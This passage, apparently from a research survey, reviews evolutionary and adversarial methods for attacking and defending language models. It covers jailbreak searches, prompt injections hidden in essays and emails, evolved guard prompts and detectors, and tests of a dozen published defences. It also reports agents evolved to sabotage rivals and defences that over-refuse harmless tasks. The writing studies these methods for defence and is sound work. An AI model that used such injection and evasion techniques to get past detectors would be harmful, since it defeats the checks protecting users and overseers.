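*AlcaTRAz*, from researchers at Brno University of Technology and the software company Red Hat, changes the user's message rather than the instructions. Each candidate is a tree of rules. Each rule picks a relative position in the message, such as a third of the way through, and inserts punctuation before the token there, after it or on both sides. This can disrupt jailbreaks because many depend on exact wording or formatting, and an ordinary question usually remains clear with a few stray symbols in it.

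The fitness function subtracts the judge's harm scores, from 0 to 10 per response, and a penalty for lengthening the message. It has no term for helpfulness. The researchers expected the length penalty and a cap on insertions, set at 60% of the message's length, to protect harmless questions. The penalty's weight is only 0.01, so it never exceeds 0.006 points per message, and any real protection had to come from the cap.

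A population of 50 trees evolved over 105 generations on 230 training prompts, made from ten cybersecurity requests, each written plainly and with 22 jailbreak methods. That comes to about 1.2 million calls to the target model and as many to the judge. The researchers then applied the winning tree to 33 open models with up to 35 billion parameters and compared it with three existing defences, including Llama Guard, a separate model that filters unsafe text, and RA-LLM, which randomly drops parts of the message.

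| Defence | Mean harm score | Responses scoring 8–10 for harm | Mean score on harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.65 | 49.8% | 8.62 |
| Llama Guard | 1.30 | 6.0% | 1.10 |
| RA-LLM | 5.52 | 52.7% | 8.28 |
| Goal Prioritization | 5.98 | 54.8% | 5.70 |
| *AlcaTRAz* | 4.48 | 26.9% | 8.35 |

A loss of 0.27 points on harmless questions is small, especially for a search that never measured helpfulness. But the test consisted of short questions from Quora. Nobody tested inserting punctuation into program code, a formula or a data file, where it could do much more damage. Llama Guard's very low score on harmless questions is a weak basis for comparison because, as the paper acknowledges, it may be due to how Llama Guard was configured.

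The defence also works partly by confusing the model. With the defence in place, the most common harm score was 2, which the scoring guide describes as barely relevant or useful. The paper calls this a near-refusal, but a muddled answer would get the same score. Some of the largest improvements were on attacks that hide the request in a cipher, where the median harm score fell from 9 to 2. Extra punctuation can make a cipher impossible to decode. An attack that finds its suffix by random search still had a median of 8.

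It is unclear whether evolution was necessary, because the researchers didn't compare the winning tree with the same amount of punctuation at random positions. They call this the decisive missing experiment. They also used the same judge for the search and the final test. Since the tree is fixed, an attacker who learned it could optimise a jailbreak with the insertions already in place. The researchers don't claim the method would withstand this attack, and they recommend it only as one layer among several.

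### Prompts in place of alignment training

The searches described so far try to prevent particular failures. In *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models*, Singla, Wang and colleagues (2024) had the broader aim of making a model behave like a well-trained assistant through its prompt alone. They optimised a system prompt together with sample questions and answers for the model to imitate. They searched for the system prompt with beam search, which is similar to evolutionary search without crossover. It keeps the two best prompts, has GPT-4 Turbo write three revisions of each, and repeats this up to 20 times.

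The scoring method is unusual. For each question, GPT-4 Turbo chooses two to five relevant criteria from a list of 14, which includes factuality, safety and empathy, or proposes new ones. It might choose admitting ignorance for a question about today's news, for example, and creativity for a poem request. It then rates the answer from 1 to 5 on each criterion, and the average is the reward.

The next table gives the average ratings that another version of GPT-4 Turbo assigned on a standard benchmark. URIAL is a hand-written prompt with examples. The last column shows results for the version of the same model that its developer trained as an assistant, using only a basic prompt.

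| Untuned model | Basic prompt | URIAL | Optimised prompt | Trained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.10 | 3.56 | 4.06 | 3.66 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.02 | 3.97 | 4.23 | 4.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.83 | 3.78 | 3.88 | 4.07 |

Prompting beat the developer's own training for the first two models but not for Llama 3. The URIAL result for Llama 3 is doubtful because all its component scores exactly match those of another model in the paper, which looks like a copying error.

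Most of the improvement came from the examples. With the trained version of Mistral, the basic prompt scored 3.66, the optimised system prompt alone 3.67, the optimised examples alone 4.04, and both together 4.06. When Singla and colleagues sampled the same number of prompts without building on earlier ones, the score was 4.02, so the search itself added only 0.04 points. Most jailbreak papers lack this kind of equal-budget comparison.

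"Aligned" here mainly means that GPT-4 rated the answers highly. Singla and colleagues left out the benchmark's safety ratings because every method already scored high on them, so their published gains concern other qualities. For the trained Mistral model, depth rose from 2.97 to 3.68 and engagement from 3.26 to 3.99, but factuality rose only from 3.64 to 3.80. The evolved prompts include sensible rules, such as admitting the limits of one's knowledge, but also instructions to tell stories and connect emotionally, which many people would consider a matter of style or even a way of keeping users hooked.

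Later work shows that prompting can adapt a model to principles without a search. In *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people supply the principles, and the model writes an answer and then reasons explicitly about whether the answer follows them. Bell and colleagues report better conformance than with ordinary example-based prompting, with most of the improvement coming from fewer rare but serious violations. Since people choose the principles, there's no risk that a search will replace them with text that merely scores well.

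### Evolved constitutions

In AI alignment, a constitution is a written set of principles for a model to follow. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, evolved one for a small society of six language-model agents. The agents live on a grid of 36 squares for 40 turns, in two teams that gather materials for two building projects. Every ten turns, the simulation removes the agent that has contributed least, which gives each agent a reason to sabotage its rivals. The fitness is

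$$S = \max(0,\; 0.5P + 0.3V - 0.2C),$$

where $P$ is the completed share of the projects, $V$ the share of agents still alive and $C$ the frequency of attacks and thefts. Since four of the six agents always die, $V$ can't exceed one third, and the highest possible score is 0.6.

Three populations of ten constitutions evolved in parallel for 30 rounds and exchanged their best members every five rounds. A language model wrote the revisions after reading the scores. The starting constitution contained instructions for agents to sabotage opponents and hoard resources. The table also includes a human-written constitution, with instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest, and one that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in a single attempt.

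| Constitution | Productivity term | Survival term | Conflict term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 0.131 | 0.000 | −0.200 | 0.000 |
| Human-written | 0.149 | 0.100 | 0.000 | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude | 0.254 | 0.100 | −0.018 | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 0.456 | 0.100 | 0.000 | 0.556 |

The evolved constitution has seven rules in strict priority order. The first is to deposit any needed material immediately, without moving or gathering on that turn. Others tell agents to seek whatever their team lacks most and to announce a find only if it is large. Agents spent 0.9% of their actions on messages and other social acts under the evolved constitution, compared with 62% under the human-written one, where they often announced that they were about to gather wood. Kumar and colleagues conclude that specific rules coordinate agents better than abstract principles because each agent can predict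 what the others will do.

That is a useful finding about efficiency, but the evolved rules were no more ethical than the human-written constitution. Their entire 0.307-point advantage comes from productivity, since conflict was already zero. The human-written rules forbid harming others, whereas the evolved rules allow an agent to retaliate, and their stated reason for avoiding conflict is that it "protects score".

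The comparison with Claude is also less fair than it appears. According to the paper, Claude was given the objective, but the printed prompt describes the game without giving the scoring formula and states that there is no explicit winner. The model that revised the evolving constitutions received the scores after every trial and had instructions to look for wasted turns. A better baseline would have given Claude the formula and a few rounds of feedback.

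The productivity figures don't fit the paper's description of the game. The two projects need 300 units of material, and an agent gathers one unit per turn. One agent dies every ten turns, so the group has 180 turns of work in total and could complete at most 60% of the projects even if it did nothing but gather. The reported figure is 91%. Either agents gathered more per turn than the paper states, or the program measured progress differently. The ranking of the constitutions could still be right if the same program scored all of them.

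### The same search with other scores

If a search produces good behaviour only because the score rewards it, a different score should produce different behaviour. In *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) evolved a different kind of constitution, which lists good and bad strategies for editing a prompt to reach a stated goal. An automatic rater marks each output as desirable or not, and in some experiments the desirable output is a wrong answer to a mathematics problem or a picture that doesn't match its description.

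Their search scores a constitution by how well a language model that has read it can predict which edits will work, so it selects accurate descriptions of a model's weaknesses. Such a constitution could help a developer fix those weaknesses or an attacker exploit them. One evolved strategy, adding irrelevant variables to a mathematics problem, confused GPT-5 but had little effect on Gemini 2.5 or o4-mini. On average, edits guided by a constitution succeeded 1.86 times as often as edits without one.

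A follow-up to the grid experiment tested the evolved rules against opponents. Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, gave three agents the evolved constitution and evolved another constitution for three rivals, on a larger grid and without the regular eliminations. The rivals' behaviour depended on their score:

- When the search rewarded only the rivals' own success, they started out hostile but turned into productive builders. Their score was almost uncorrelated with that of the cooperative team (0.09).
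- When it rewarded their lead over the cooperative team, they never gained one in 30 generations. They trailed by 0.27 on average and by 0.08 at best.
- When it rewarded only damage to the cooperative team, they pushed that team's score down to 0.13 within five generations.

The damage did not last in the third case. By generation 30, the cooperative team's score had recovered to 0.49, and the rivals' constitution had acquired productive rules that brought them no reward. This search tested each candidate in only two games; when it used five, the rivals stayed destructive throughout. Kumar and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to noisy scores and partly to the language model that wrote the revisions, which tended to add productive rules. Each result comes from a single run, but together they suggest that a mutating model's tendencies can counteract a harmful objective until candidates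 are scored more accurately.

The second case does not show that the cooperative constitution is robust, and Kumar and colleagues are careful not to claim that it does. They also wrote a 20-line program by hand that walks up to the nearest opponent and attacks, and it killed every agent on the cooperative team by turn 8. The evolved rivals had failed because the search was weak, so a defender who relied on that search alone would have badly overestimated the constitution's robustness.

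## Experiments in which evolved attacks train the defence

An attack search produces prompts that a defence failed to stop, and a developer can train the defence on them. Some researchers run the search once, while others alternate between search and training, running a new search against each new version of the defence. Alternating takes much more computation, but its advocates expect the resulting defence to resist attacks in general, including kinds that were not in its training data.

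### Attacks evolved once

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) is the best-known early example. Its quality-diversity search fills a grid in which each row is a type of harm and each column is a style of attack. A language model mutates an existing prompt to fit a chosen square, and a judge compares the target model's answer to the new prompt with its answer to the square's current prompt. The search keeps whichever prompt led to the more harmful answer. A defender needs this variety because a model trained on many attacks of one style may learn to resist only that style.

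The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to refuse the prompts from several grids. On prompts from other grids, the attack success rate fell from about 92% to under 1%. But when they ran the whole search again against the fine-tuned model, it found different prompts and still reached an attack success rate of about 39%.

*EvoRefuse* (2025) evolves harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. The method is much like a jailbreak search, except that a refusal counts as success. It produced a test set of 582 requests and a training set of 3,000 requests paired with helpful answers. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the training set reduced over-refusal more than fine-tuning on earlier datasets did, with no apparent loss of safety. Such data is useful to anyone who trains on evolved attacks, because attacks alone only teach a model when to refuse.

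### Attack and defence prompts that evolve in turn

*AEGIS* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) tested alternation on attacks by real people. Some students in a course at National Taiwan University had inserted hidden instructions to an automated grader into their essays. The experiment alternates between evolving an instruction of this kind and evolving a prompt that a model uses to detect such instructions.

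The attacker wants to escape detection and to raise the grade. Let $e$ be the share of attacks that escape, $s$ the essay's normal grade, $s'$ its grade with the injection and $s_{\max}$ the top grade. The attack score is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{s' - s}{s_{\max} - s}.$$

An injection that escapes half the time and turns a 6 into a 9 out of 10 scores 0.625. The defence score is the average of two shares: the injections that the prompt detects and the honest essays that it passes. One round goes as follows:

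1. The program holds the best detection prompt fixed and collects cases in which an attack did badly. A language model reads them, writes suggestions and revises the attack.
2. The program scores the revised attacks and keeps the best few. After eight repetitions, it picks the attack that does best on a separate set of essays.
3. The program holds that attack fixed and revises the detection prompt in the same way.

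Both sides thus run the same optimiser with different scores. Its edits resemble GEPA's reflection more than genetic operators, because each one responds to a written criticism and there is no crossover. Only the candidate pool and the selection from it are evolutionary.

Liu and colleagues trained on 50 essays written by GPT. They tested the detection prompts on 143 student essays whose injections had earned full marks without being detected, and on 100 honest essays from the same course. They tested the attacks against a fixed, hand-written detection prompt.

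| Round | Evolved attacks that escape | Share of possible grade increase | Student injections detected | Honest essays passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 1% | 8% | 99% |
| 2 | 99% | 67% | 75% | 88% |
| 4 | 96% | 87% | 78% | 89% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 79% | 89% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 84% | 88% |

The hand-written prompt detected 64% of the students' injections and passed 91% of the honest essays. Evolution raised the detection rate by 20 points, but it also raised the false alarm rate by two or three points. The exact increase is unclear because the paper gives the evolved prompt's pass rate for honest essays, the last figure in the table, as both 88% and 89%.

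Most of the gain in detection came in the first round, which brought it to 68%. The other seven rounds added 16 points. The attacks escaped detection from the start, but the early ones did so only because they barely changed the grade. The attacks faced a fixed opponent in this test, so the table can't show which side was ahead at the end. The paper doesn't report how the final attack performed against the final detection prompt.

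The winning evolved prompt seems to help the model distinguish injected essays from clean ones. Its $d'$, a measure from signal detection theory, is about 2.2, compared with about 1.7 for the hand-written prompt. It may also have made the model more suspicious, because it tells the model to report an injection whenever there is any ambiguity. If ten essays in a thousand contained injections, the model would catch about eight of them and wrongly flag about 109 honest students. It could reasonably be used to choose essays for a person to check, but not to decide who had cheated.

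How well the prompt works also depends heavily on the model using it. Liu and colleagues evolved the prompt on GPT-4.1-mini. With it, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 98% of the injections, but the cheaper Flash-Lite detected only 39% and GPT-4.1-nano 15%. When they ran the search on Flash-Lite, detection reached 89% within four rounds, though with more false alarms.

The abstract of *EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also describes an attacker and a guard that improve together, but in the paper's method only the guard learns. The attacks come from running two existing methods, GCG and AutoDAN-Turbo, on 80 harmful requests against one small model. When a classifier flags a request, the guard replaces it with a summary, a list of risks and instructions for a safe answer. A scoring model then rates the target model's reply, and the guard tries again if the rating is too low. The guard trains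 on pairs of better and worse attempts.

With this defence in place, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 5.6% to 11.3% of requests against four small open models, compared with 30.5% to 45.3% without it. The attack could adapt to the defended model over 20 iterations, but the guard had trained on attacks by the same method. The defence made ordinary answers only slightly worse. For example, GPT-5's win rate on harmless requests fell from 97.6% to 95.2%. Letting the guard try twice often helped, but five or ten tries added little more.

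### Retraining the model or its guard

A prompt can hold a limited number of instructions, and another model may respond to them differently. Several newer systems therefore keep the evolutionary attacker but use the attacks it finds to update model weights.

*Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that read images as well as text. The attacker evolves the text and leaves the image unchanged. Crossover applies the structure of a successful attack to a failed one with a different aim. In another operation, a language model describes how a successful prompt differs from a failed one of the same family, then makes a similar change to another prompt. Against a fixed target, these operations raised attack success on one benchmark from 39% to between 63% and 79%, depending on which model made the changes, whereas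 mutation alone soon stopped producing improvements.

In the full system, each successful attack goes into a permanent archive. The program rewrites the target's harmful answer as a refusal, and the target then trains on the archive mixed with a much larger number of harmless conversations. Shi and colleagues ran three generations with a population of 20. Attacks from outside the training set succeeded against Qwen3-VL-8B 20.9% of the time before any training, 7.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, and 2.5% after training on the evolving archive.

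The last two figures are consistent with six and two successes out of about 80 attempts, so the advantage over ordinary fine-tuning could be due to chance. The over-refusal results are more convincing. Without an added defence, neither model refused any of the harmless requests in the test. When Shi and colleagues added a defensive system prompt called AdaShield, the ordinarily fine-tuned model refused 40% of harmless requests and the model trained on the archive refused 7.5%, with the same attack success. If the test had 40 requests, as the percentages suggest, that is 16 refusals against three.

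*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the target model unchanged and trains a separate guard that labels each request safe or unsafe. The attacker draws on a growing pool of written strategies for disguising a request. New strategies come from public sources and from mutation and crossover, and each enters the pool only if it works against a small test model. The attacker also learns which strategy to add when another has failed. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, attack success fell from 78% with the full system to 57% without mutation and crossover, and to 52% without new strategies from public sources.

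The guard starts as Qwen3Guard, an existing open model, and trains for 20 rounds. Each round uses 500 examples, of which 450 are harmless. The attacker disguises half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones, and aims to make the guard misjudge both. If it disguised only the harmful ones, the guard could learn to block anything with an odd format.

That is roughly what happened when Qi and colleagues removed parts of the training. The table shows how many harmless requests the guard let through. PIQA contains everyday questions about physical objects, and JBB-Benign contains harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

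| Training | PIQA | JBB-Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| Harmless requests without disguises | 81.5% | 59.0% |
| No harmless requests | 58.2% | 25.0% |

Both reduced versions caught more harmful requests than the full system, so a developer judging only by attack success would have preferred them. The full guard recognised an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine benchmarks, up from 84.7% for Qwen3Guard. It still blocked one in five of the JBB-Benign requests, but the next-best guard Qi and colleagues mention blocked about two in five.

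### Agents and hidden instructions

An agent that reads a malicious email has to ignore the hidden instructions and still finish its user's task. If it refuses everything, it clearly fails the task, so usefulness is easier to measure than in a chat.

In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) search for injections with a tree whose branches represent the moment of attack, the method and the exact wording. They favour branches that succeed often and that lead the agent astray only after several normal steps, because existing defences seem to rely on obvious signs. When they rewrote 48 standard injections to make the agent depart from its task later, without changing the attacker's goals, success against TSGuard, a trained filter, rose from 8% to 54%.

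The agent then trains by reinforcement learning, with separate rewards for resisting the injection and for making progress on the task. On the AgentDojo benchmark, attack success against an agent built on Qwen2.5 7B fell from 36.4% to 4.2%. When there was no attack, the share of tasks the agent completed rose from 63% to 78%, but an agent trained without the reward for progress completed 57%.

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train both attacker and defender. Both start from the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, and the attacker can place several injections in one task and revise each based on the defender's earlier behaviour. The defender receives 1 for finishing the task safely, −0.2 for failing safely and −1 if the attack succeeds. If the attack would succeed with probability $q$, and the defender always finishes the task when the attack fails, trying the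 task earns $1 - 2q$ on average. This is better than giving up as long as $q$ is below 0.6, so the reward discourages giving up quite strongly.

In a final stage, saved attackers challenge two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The defender learns to imitate the runs in which these models completed the task safely.

| Defender | Adaptive attack success | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
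| Before training | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Trained against fixed attacks | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Trained against the current attacker | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Trained against current and past attackers | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| After imitation of stronger models | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Imitation made by far the largest difference, and GLM-5.2 was already very resistant, with an attack success rate of 0.4%. The contest between attacker and defender also helped. When Zhang and colleagues tried imitation without the contest, using an untrained defender and examples that the stronger models had produced under fixed attacks, attack success was 15.0%. It fell to 9.0% when they started from the defender that had been through the contest, to 6.0% when they instead used examples produced under the evolved attackers, and to 0.25% when they did both.

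They also tested two older defenders trained against evolving jailbreaks in conversation. Only 2.4% of adaptive injections succeeded against one of them, from a system called Lifelong Safety Alignment. But it completed only 8% of tasks without an attack, so the low score probably reflects its inability to do the tasks more than its resistance to attacks.

### What evolving attacks add to fixed ones

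Four of these studies compare evolving attacks with a fixed set. In the table, lower is better.

| Study | Measure | Fixed attacks | Evolving attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Success of attacks from outside the training set | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| Qi and colleagues | Harmful prompts missed | 10.4% | 5.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Injection success on AgentDojo | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, before imitation | Adaptive injection success | 31.0% | 25.8% |

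Training against evolving attacks worked better than training against a fixed set every time, and in three of the four studies it cut the remaining failures by at least half. Part of the advantage may come from having better attacks rather than from attack and defence adapting to each other. Yang and colleagues used a benchmark's original injections as their fixed set, and Zhang and colleagues used a collection of templates. A fixed set from a stronger source could have produced a better defence.

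Qi and colleagues ran the fairest version, because their fixed set came from the fully evolved attacker and had the same number of examples and the same budget. After training on that set, the guard missed 10.4% of harmful prompts. Letting the same attacker, with its pool of strategies frozen, write new prompts against each version of the guard reduced this to 7.5%. Evolving the pool along with the guard reduced it to 5.0%. So about half of the gain came from fresh attacks on the current guard, which takes less compute than evolving both sides. When the attacker's pool grew without feedback from the guard, the guard missed 8.3%, slightly worse than with the frozen pool. The paper reports a single random seed, so differences of about a point may mean little.

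Yang and colleagues' results show that attack success against a fixed set of injections can be misleading during training. It fell from 40% to under 5% in three rounds and eventually to zero, but the resulting agent still failed on 9.7% of the benchmark's test. With an evolving attacker, attack success during training fell more slowly and never reached zero, although the agent did better on the test.

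### Cycling and forgetting

Dong and colleagues describe co-evolution with coupled updates, in which each side responds to the other's current population. The two sides can therefore cycle through the same attacks and defences. Suppose there are three attacks and three possible defences. Defence A fails only against attack 1, B only against attack 2 and C only against attack 3. If the developer uses A, the attacker finds attack 1. The developer switches to B, which stops attack 1, and the attacker finds attack 2. The developer switches to C, the attacker finds attack 3, and the developer goes back to A.

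Each step looks like progress, because the new defence always stops the latest attack. Someone who records only the current attack's success against the current defence will see it rise and fall but can't tell whether either side has improved. Testing each defence against an archive of old attacks would reveal the problem, since every defence fails against one of the three, and would push the search towards a fourth defence that stops them all.

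To check for cycling, researchers can save both sides at several stages and test every attacker against every defender. Qi and colleagues did this at seven stages. Later guards resisted early attackers better than early guards had, and later attackers succeeded more often against early guards. The attacker from the stage with 150 strategies succeeded 84% of the time against the guard from the stage with 50. This pattern fits steady improvement on both sides. The design may partly explain it, since the attacker's pool keeps old strategies and each guard starts from the previous one's weights.

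Li and colleagues' classifier provides a smaller test of forgetting. Further training on attacks by TAP, a method it hadn't trained on before, cut the share of TAP attacks it missed on Qwen-7B from 15.3% to 0.9%. Its miss rate on GCG attacks, which were in its original training, rose from zero to 0.6%, a small loss compared with the gain on TAP.

Keeping past opponents seems to help only modestly by itself. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, it lowered attack success from 28.1% to 25.8%, but each version was trained only once. Their final defender was also still somewhat vulnerable to old attackers. When four saved attackers had two tries each, the share of cases with at least one success rose from 0.25% after one try to 4.97% after eight. Eight independent tries at 0.25% each would give only about 2%, so the saved attackers probably had different strengths, and testing with just one would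 have missed part of the risk.

### Overfitting to one's own attacker

A defence can block every attack it was trained on and still fail against other kinds. To test for this, Qi and colleagues kept some families of attack out of the whole process. The success rate of these attacks fell from 54% against an early guard to 26% against the last one. When the attacker's pool stayed fixed at 50 strategies, the final rate was 49%. Evolution therefore helped the guard generalise to unfamiliar attacks, but about a quarter of them still worked, even though nobody had adapted them to the guard.

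Whether an attacker adapts to the defender can make a large difference. Qi and colleagues tested their own attacker against the released defenders from Lifelong Safety Alignment and MAGIC, another system that trains an attacking and a defending model together. With up to 60 queries per request, the attacker succeeded 92% of the time against the Lifelong Safety Alignment defender and 97% to 100% of the time against three versions of the MAGIC defender. They didn't publish a test of their own guard against somebody else's adaptive attacker.

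Yang and colleagues tested their agent, without further training, against other people's adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time in one collection and 12.4% in another, compared with 4.2% for AgentDojo's standard injections. Against the best of the three rival defences they tested, the rates were 18.9% and 17.5%. They also report good results on a set of delayed attacks, but those attacks came from their own search, so the results are weaker evidence of how the agent would handle unfamiliar attackers.

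Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a different attacker might find weaknesses that theirs misses, because their attacker and defender started from the same model. Their external tests support this concern. The imitation stage cut their own attacker's success from 25.8% to 0.2%. It also cut success from 17.4% to 2.0% on the harder version of InjecAgent, a fixed collection of injections by other researchers. But on AgentLAB, where GPT-5.4 wrote injections that adapted to the agent, success fell only from 15.8% to 14.1%. The tasks differ between these benchmarks, so the change of attacker may not explain the whole gap.

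## What adaptive attacks show about measuring robustness

A defence may resist only the attacker it trained against, so the most informative test is an attack designed specifically to break the finished defence. Nasr and colleagues ran such tests on 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded at least about 90% of the time against ten of the defences.

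### Twelve defences under new attacks

Nasr and colleagues used gradient attacks, reinforcement learning, genetic search and human attackers. They chose the attacks that seemed most likely to work against each defence, so the 12 results can't be used to rank the defences. They ran the genetic search against eight of the defences, all on prompt injections from the AgentDojo benchmark.

In this search, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads earlier injections with their results and writes new ones, and the program keeps the best of each kind. A critic model rates every attempt from 1 to 10, so the search can rank even the attempts that failed. The choice of evolutionary algorithm seemed to matter little, since a simpler one with a single population did worse in only a few settings.

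The table shows results for two of the four tested models. The static test used a fixed injection that comes with AgentDojo, and the search had up to 800 queries per case. The last column shows how many of the benchmark's ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
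| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

The static injection never worked against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so all eight set-ups would have looked perfectly safe in a static test. The search broke between 47% and 81% of the cases. The choice of model also mattered more than most of the defences. Without any defence, the search's success rate was 25 points lower against GPT-5 Mini than against Gemini, and only PIGuard reduced its success against Gemini by that much.

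Spotlighting is a prompting defence that marks off outside data from instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching is one that repeats the user's request after the data. Static attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the search succeeded over 95% of the time. The 1% came from combining Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, a model already trained against injections. On Gemini, static injections succeeded almost as often with Spotlighting as with no defence.

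Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences added no robustness. One apparent exception in their results is Spotlighting, which lowered the search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. With 80 cases, that difference is too large to be sampling error alone. But the search ran only once per case and its results varied a lot between runs, so the test would need to be repeated to confirm the effect.

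RPO, a defensive suffix optimised against a changing set of jailbreaks, did no better. A reinforcement learning attack succeeded against it on 98% of harmful requests, and a gradient attack succeeded on 96%. RPO is the closest of the 12 defences to an evolved defensive prompt, so its failure is a bad sign for the whole approach. But it isn't direct evidence about evolutionary search for either attack or defence, because RPO's developers used gradients and nobody ran the genetic search against it. Defensive Prompt Patch did come from evolutionary search, and attacks on it also succeeded much more often in adaptive tests than in static ones.

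Defences trained against attacks also failed. The reported success rate of attacks on MetaSecAlign was 2% on a static version of AgentDojo, but the search reached 96%. Data Sentinel trains its detector with a minimax objective, but a reinforcement-learning attacker still redirected the protected model to a different task, which the model performed about as accurately as with no defence.

PIGuard resisted the attacks best of the detectors, but with it the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it. Some of PIGuard's resistance may come from blocking harmless data. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would be as resistant if its developers tuned it to an acceptable rate of false alarms.

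Attacks on the MELON defence provide a rare measurement of how much information about a defence helps an attacker. The search succeeded 76% of the time against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B when the mutating model had no information about the defence, and 95% of the time when the researchers gave that model a description of MELON.

### People against the search

More than 500 people also attacked these systems in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. People and the search both attempted 29 combinations of model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them.

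That comparison favours people, because it pools everyone's attempts but counts only one run of the search. Only three participants tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two more combinations than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. So the genetic search was roughly as good as a dedicated individual. But a developer who had relied on the search alone would have missed nine weaknesses that people found.

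The competition's success rates per submission are harder to interpret. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 29% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 44% with it. Spotlighting probably didn't cause the increase. The prizes rewarded short injections, so participants who had found one that worked had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, and a few of them could raise the rate considerably.

### What a successful attack proves

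An attack can prove that a defence is breakable, but it provides little evidence of robustness if it fails. Nasr and colleagues therefore say that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". They also warn developers not to treat the paper's attacks as a target. Once a defence has trained against a particular search, surviving that search is much weaker evidence of robustness.

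Their results don't show that every possible defence fails. They left out systems that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside data, because injections in most of the chosen scenarios couldn't change the plan. Such systems can handle only some tasks, but on those tasks their protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

Nasr and colleagues assume the attacker has plenty of computing power and ask whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. They consider a defence not really secure if a day's work on a cluster of ordinary GPUs can break it. A common objection is that real attackers have limited resources. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) instead proposes reporting risk as a function of the attacker's computing power, to separate attacks that are possible from those that are feasible.

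The assumption mattered little for the genetic search. Its successful attacks took a median of 13 queries against undefended Gemini and 46 against Gemini with PIGuard. The highest median for any combination of model and defence was 110. Sending that many queries to a stranger's email assistant might get an attacker noticed, but the attacker could practise on their own account with the same product.

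Another reply is that a defence can be useful without being unbreakable. Nasr and colleagues accept this for detectors, which can block unsophisticated attacks. MELON also seems to have made the competition harder. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, the share of successful submissions fell from 11.1% to 0.4%.

*TRACE* (2026) suggests measuring such partial protection by how much effort an attacker needs for each successful jailbreak, calculated as the average effort per request divided by the success rate. It then compares this with the effort needed against the undefended model, so a defence that triples the effort gets an index of 3.

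The index depends on when the attacker gives up, though. Suppose that 70% of requests fall after 46 queries each and the other 30% never fall (invented proportions). If the attacker stops after 200 queries, each success costs

$$\frac{0.7 \times 46 + 0.3 \times 200}{0.7} \approx 132$$

queries. If the attacker stops after 800, it costs 389. The same defence then looks almost three times as strong, although nothing about it has changed, so the index means little without the stopping point.

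### A later defence tested with genetic search

Some later defences are designed against adaptive attacks from the start. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to check, before each action, whether it follows from the user's request, so they don't have to recognise an attack by its wording. The method, RETA, first trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, with a bonus for strategies unlike those it has already used. RETA then trains the agent on the successful attacks, with separate rewards for resisting the injection, finishing the task and reasoning well.

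They tested RETA with six adaptive attacks. One was a genetic search, modelled on Nasr and colleagues', that could run the complete agent up to 200 times per case. In the table, lower is better except in the last column.

| Defence | Genetic search, Qwen3 4B | Genetic search, Llama 3.1 8B | Average of six attacks, Qwen | Average of six attacks, Llama | Tasks completed under attack, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
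| None | 57.5% | 35.0% | 32.1% | 14.2% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | 50.0% | 35.0% | 33.8% | 18.8% | 65.4% |
| MetaSecAlign | 25.0% | 20.0% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| RETA | 7.5% | 5.0% | 2.9% | 3.8% | 55.8% |

Every defence faced the same attacks, so the fall in attack success from 57.5% with no defence to 7.5% with RETA is good evidence that RETA helps. The 7.5% is less reliable as an estimate of how often a determined attacker would succeed, because it comes from three successes in 40 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 20%.

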